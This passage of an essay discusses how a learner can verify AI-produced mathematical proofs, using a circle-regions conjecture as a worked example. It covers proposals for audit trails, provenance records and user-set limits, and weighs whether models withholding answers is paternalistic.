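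Hints are less useful for catching the model's mistakes. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least likely when they saw the complete solution, probably because an error may be in the part that the model left out. Ines should therefore ask for hints when she wants to learn a method, and for the full argument when she has to decide whether to believe it.

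Once she believes it, she can close the conversation and write the proof herself. Etingof wants authors to do this with every proof they take from a model. He ends his guide by asking whether, without the chat history, they could still understand and reproduce everything in the paper and take full responsibility for it. *AI use*, a set of rules for students in an MIT research programme, has them ask whether they would be comfortable defending the work to their mentor. References need separate checking, since a model may invent one, or guess an article's contents from its abstract when the article is paywalled.

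Etingof supports this method with reasons and experience, not a trial. The method is plainly slow, and he accepts that. He thinks a model should help mathematicians achieve more without reducing the time they spend on mathematics. Someone who uses a model to save time will have to choose which results to treat this way, and the best candidates are the ones she intends to build on.

The last check is a human expert, who can also judge whether the question was worth asking. For this reason, Etingof advises students to ask their advisor or another expert before starting on any research question a model has proposed. Experts have little time, so it makes sense to consult them after the easier checks, with one precise claim and a short account of the tests it has passed. People without an advisor are at a disadvantage, as Brooks found.

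### The sequence applied to the circle

Suppose Ines had followed these steps with her original conjecture that n points on a circle give 2^(n−1) pieces. She would have written down the conjecture, her 90 percent confidence in it, and a prediction that would expose an error, namely that six points should give 32 pieces.

She then asks a model for the smallest case in which such a pattern could fail, without mentioning how sure she is. It suggests six points, placed so that no three lines meet at one spot. She draws them and counts 31 regions, so she can see for herself that her conjecture is false.

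Next she gets the formula 1 + C(n, 2) + C(n, 4) and the argument for it. She asks the model to check this argument in one fresh conversation and an altered version in another. The altered version claims that any *three* points determine a crossing, which would give five pieces for three points instead of four. If the model approves both versions, she ignores its approval.

She then closes everything and tries to write out the argument. She gets stuck on why four points determine exactly one crossing, which she had accepted without noticing that she couldn't explain it. She draws four points and sees that the lines joining them are the sides and two diagonals of a quadrilateral, and that only the diagonals cross inside the circle. She uses the formula to predict 57 pieces for seven points, and checks by counting.

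Finally she shows it to a mathematician, who tells her the puzzle is old. She could have learned this much earlier by asking a model for previous work, and Etingof recommends a literature search before starting on any problem. The whole sequence is excessive for a puzzle, but it would take little time compared with spending three weeks on a false theory.

### What developers could build

All these habits depend on users to keep them up. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research (2026), proposes changes to models and the systems around them. One proposal is that an agent should be able to provide an audit trail for any conclusion, showing which evidence and tools it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and under what conditions the conclusion would no longer hold. Knowing those conditions would help Ines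 most, because they tell her where to look for a counterexample.

An audit trail is useful only if it is accurate. Marchal and colleagues concede that a model's written reasoning can be a plausible story after the fact, and that checking it against what happened inside the model would require advances in interpretability. They also warn that detailed explanations may increase users' confidence without increasing their scrutiny. In mathematics, Ines can partly avoid the first problem by checking the proof itself, but she has no proof to check when a model's output describes weighing ten studies and finding seven convincing.

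They also propose *provenance chains*, cryptographically signed records of who or what produced a piece of content, with which technology and on whose authority. Cabitza and Colombo similarly call for an "inspectable genealogy". Such records could show that a hundred pages supporting a lemma all came from one model, and so should not count as a hundred sources. They could also help Ines and her collaborators keep track of who contributed what. They would not show that the lemma is true, since a false proof can be validly signed. Marchal and colleagues warn that records tracing ideas to their authors could threaten privacy because they can be used for surveillance.

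Their "knowledge sanctuaries" would be collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge, vetted by people and protected by institutions such as libraries and universities. They would give people something to check models against, even if models come to write most of what people read. Ines could use a sanctuary to check whether the model had stated a textbook theorem correctly. It would help less with a new theorem, which wouldn't be in the collection yet, and someone would have to decide when to add it. If the curators used models to vet new entries, the collection would gradually lose its independence from models.

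In conversations, Marchal and colleagues want models to support users' reasoning instead of replacing it. In their example, a model given a user's notes asks, if the user wishes, what she thinks of their structure instead of immediately offering to turn them into an essay. They suggest grading models on such behaviour, such as whether a model identifies and respectfully challenges a hidden assumption in a request. This would test the model's behaviour, but finding out whether users become better at judging would take long studies of people. Marchal and colleagues point out that a loss of skill may take years to appear, by which time the models will have changed.

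### Who decides when a user should have to think

The phrase "if the user wishes" matters because it is paternalistic for a model to make people think for their own good. An adult who asks for a proof may have good reasons for not wanting a hint. She may have done many similar proofs, be short of time, or not care about that part of the problem, and the model often can't tell which.

A deeper objection is that epistemic agency includes directing one's own inquiry, including deciding what not to think about. If a model withholds the answer to an integral so that Ines gets practice, it protects her skill by taking over a choice that was hers. Malone and colleagues worry about employers who make experts consult an AI, or agree with it, before acting. Requiring a nurse to answer an AI's objections before every decision could have much the same effect. *Who Does What?* also mentions "alert fatigue"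 among doctors, which suggests that the nurse might soon stop reading the objections.

But this doesn't mean users should simply get whatever they prefer at the moment. In the trial by Buçinca and colleagues, higher ratings for trust and preference went with worse performance when the AI was wrong. A company that kept only the designs its users liked best would tend to remove the ones that helped them catch errors. Always supplying a finished answer also influences users, just as Coeckelbergh's supermarket influences what its shoppers buy. Someone has to choose the default. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that users may find a model that fosters critical thought unhelpful or pedantic.

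They suggest a small set of fixed limits, such as refusing to incite violence, and otherwise leaving control to the user. Within those limits, the model would by default add context that matters to society. If someone wanted to explore the internal logic of the flat-Earth theory, the model would help and also explain why scientists reject it. This is a reasonable policy for information, which users can skip, but it doesn't settle how to handle friction, which works only if users can't skip it too easily.

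The charge of paternalism is weakest when other people bear the consequences. A journal that requires authors to explain a proof before publishing it is mainly protecting readers, and a hospital that makes doctors record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's is mainly protecting patients. The hospital would need evidence that its rule works, though, and the psychiatric study suggests that it might not. Teachers also have a good case for withholding answers, since students enrolled to learn and teachers can usually judge better than students which exercises matter.

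For an adult working alone, the fairest arrangement is to let her set her own limits on the model's help. At the start of a project, Ines could tell the model to give full answers on integrals, only hints on geometry, because she is still learning it, and nothing on her main conjecture until she has entered her own guess. When she is tired and wants the answer, the model would be enforcing her own rule rather than a company's.

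Self-imposed rules won't help people who never think of making them, and they may be the people who need them most. Developers could ask everyone who starts a long project whether they want such rules, but one setting wouldn't suit everybody. When the AI was wrong on the full task in the 2021 trial, which included choosing the best replacement ingredient, forcing significantly helped people who enjoy mental effort, but not people who don't. A rule that Ines made as a beginner will also get in her way once she knows the subject. She has to be able to drop it, perhaps after a day's delay so that she doesn't drop it just because she is stuck.
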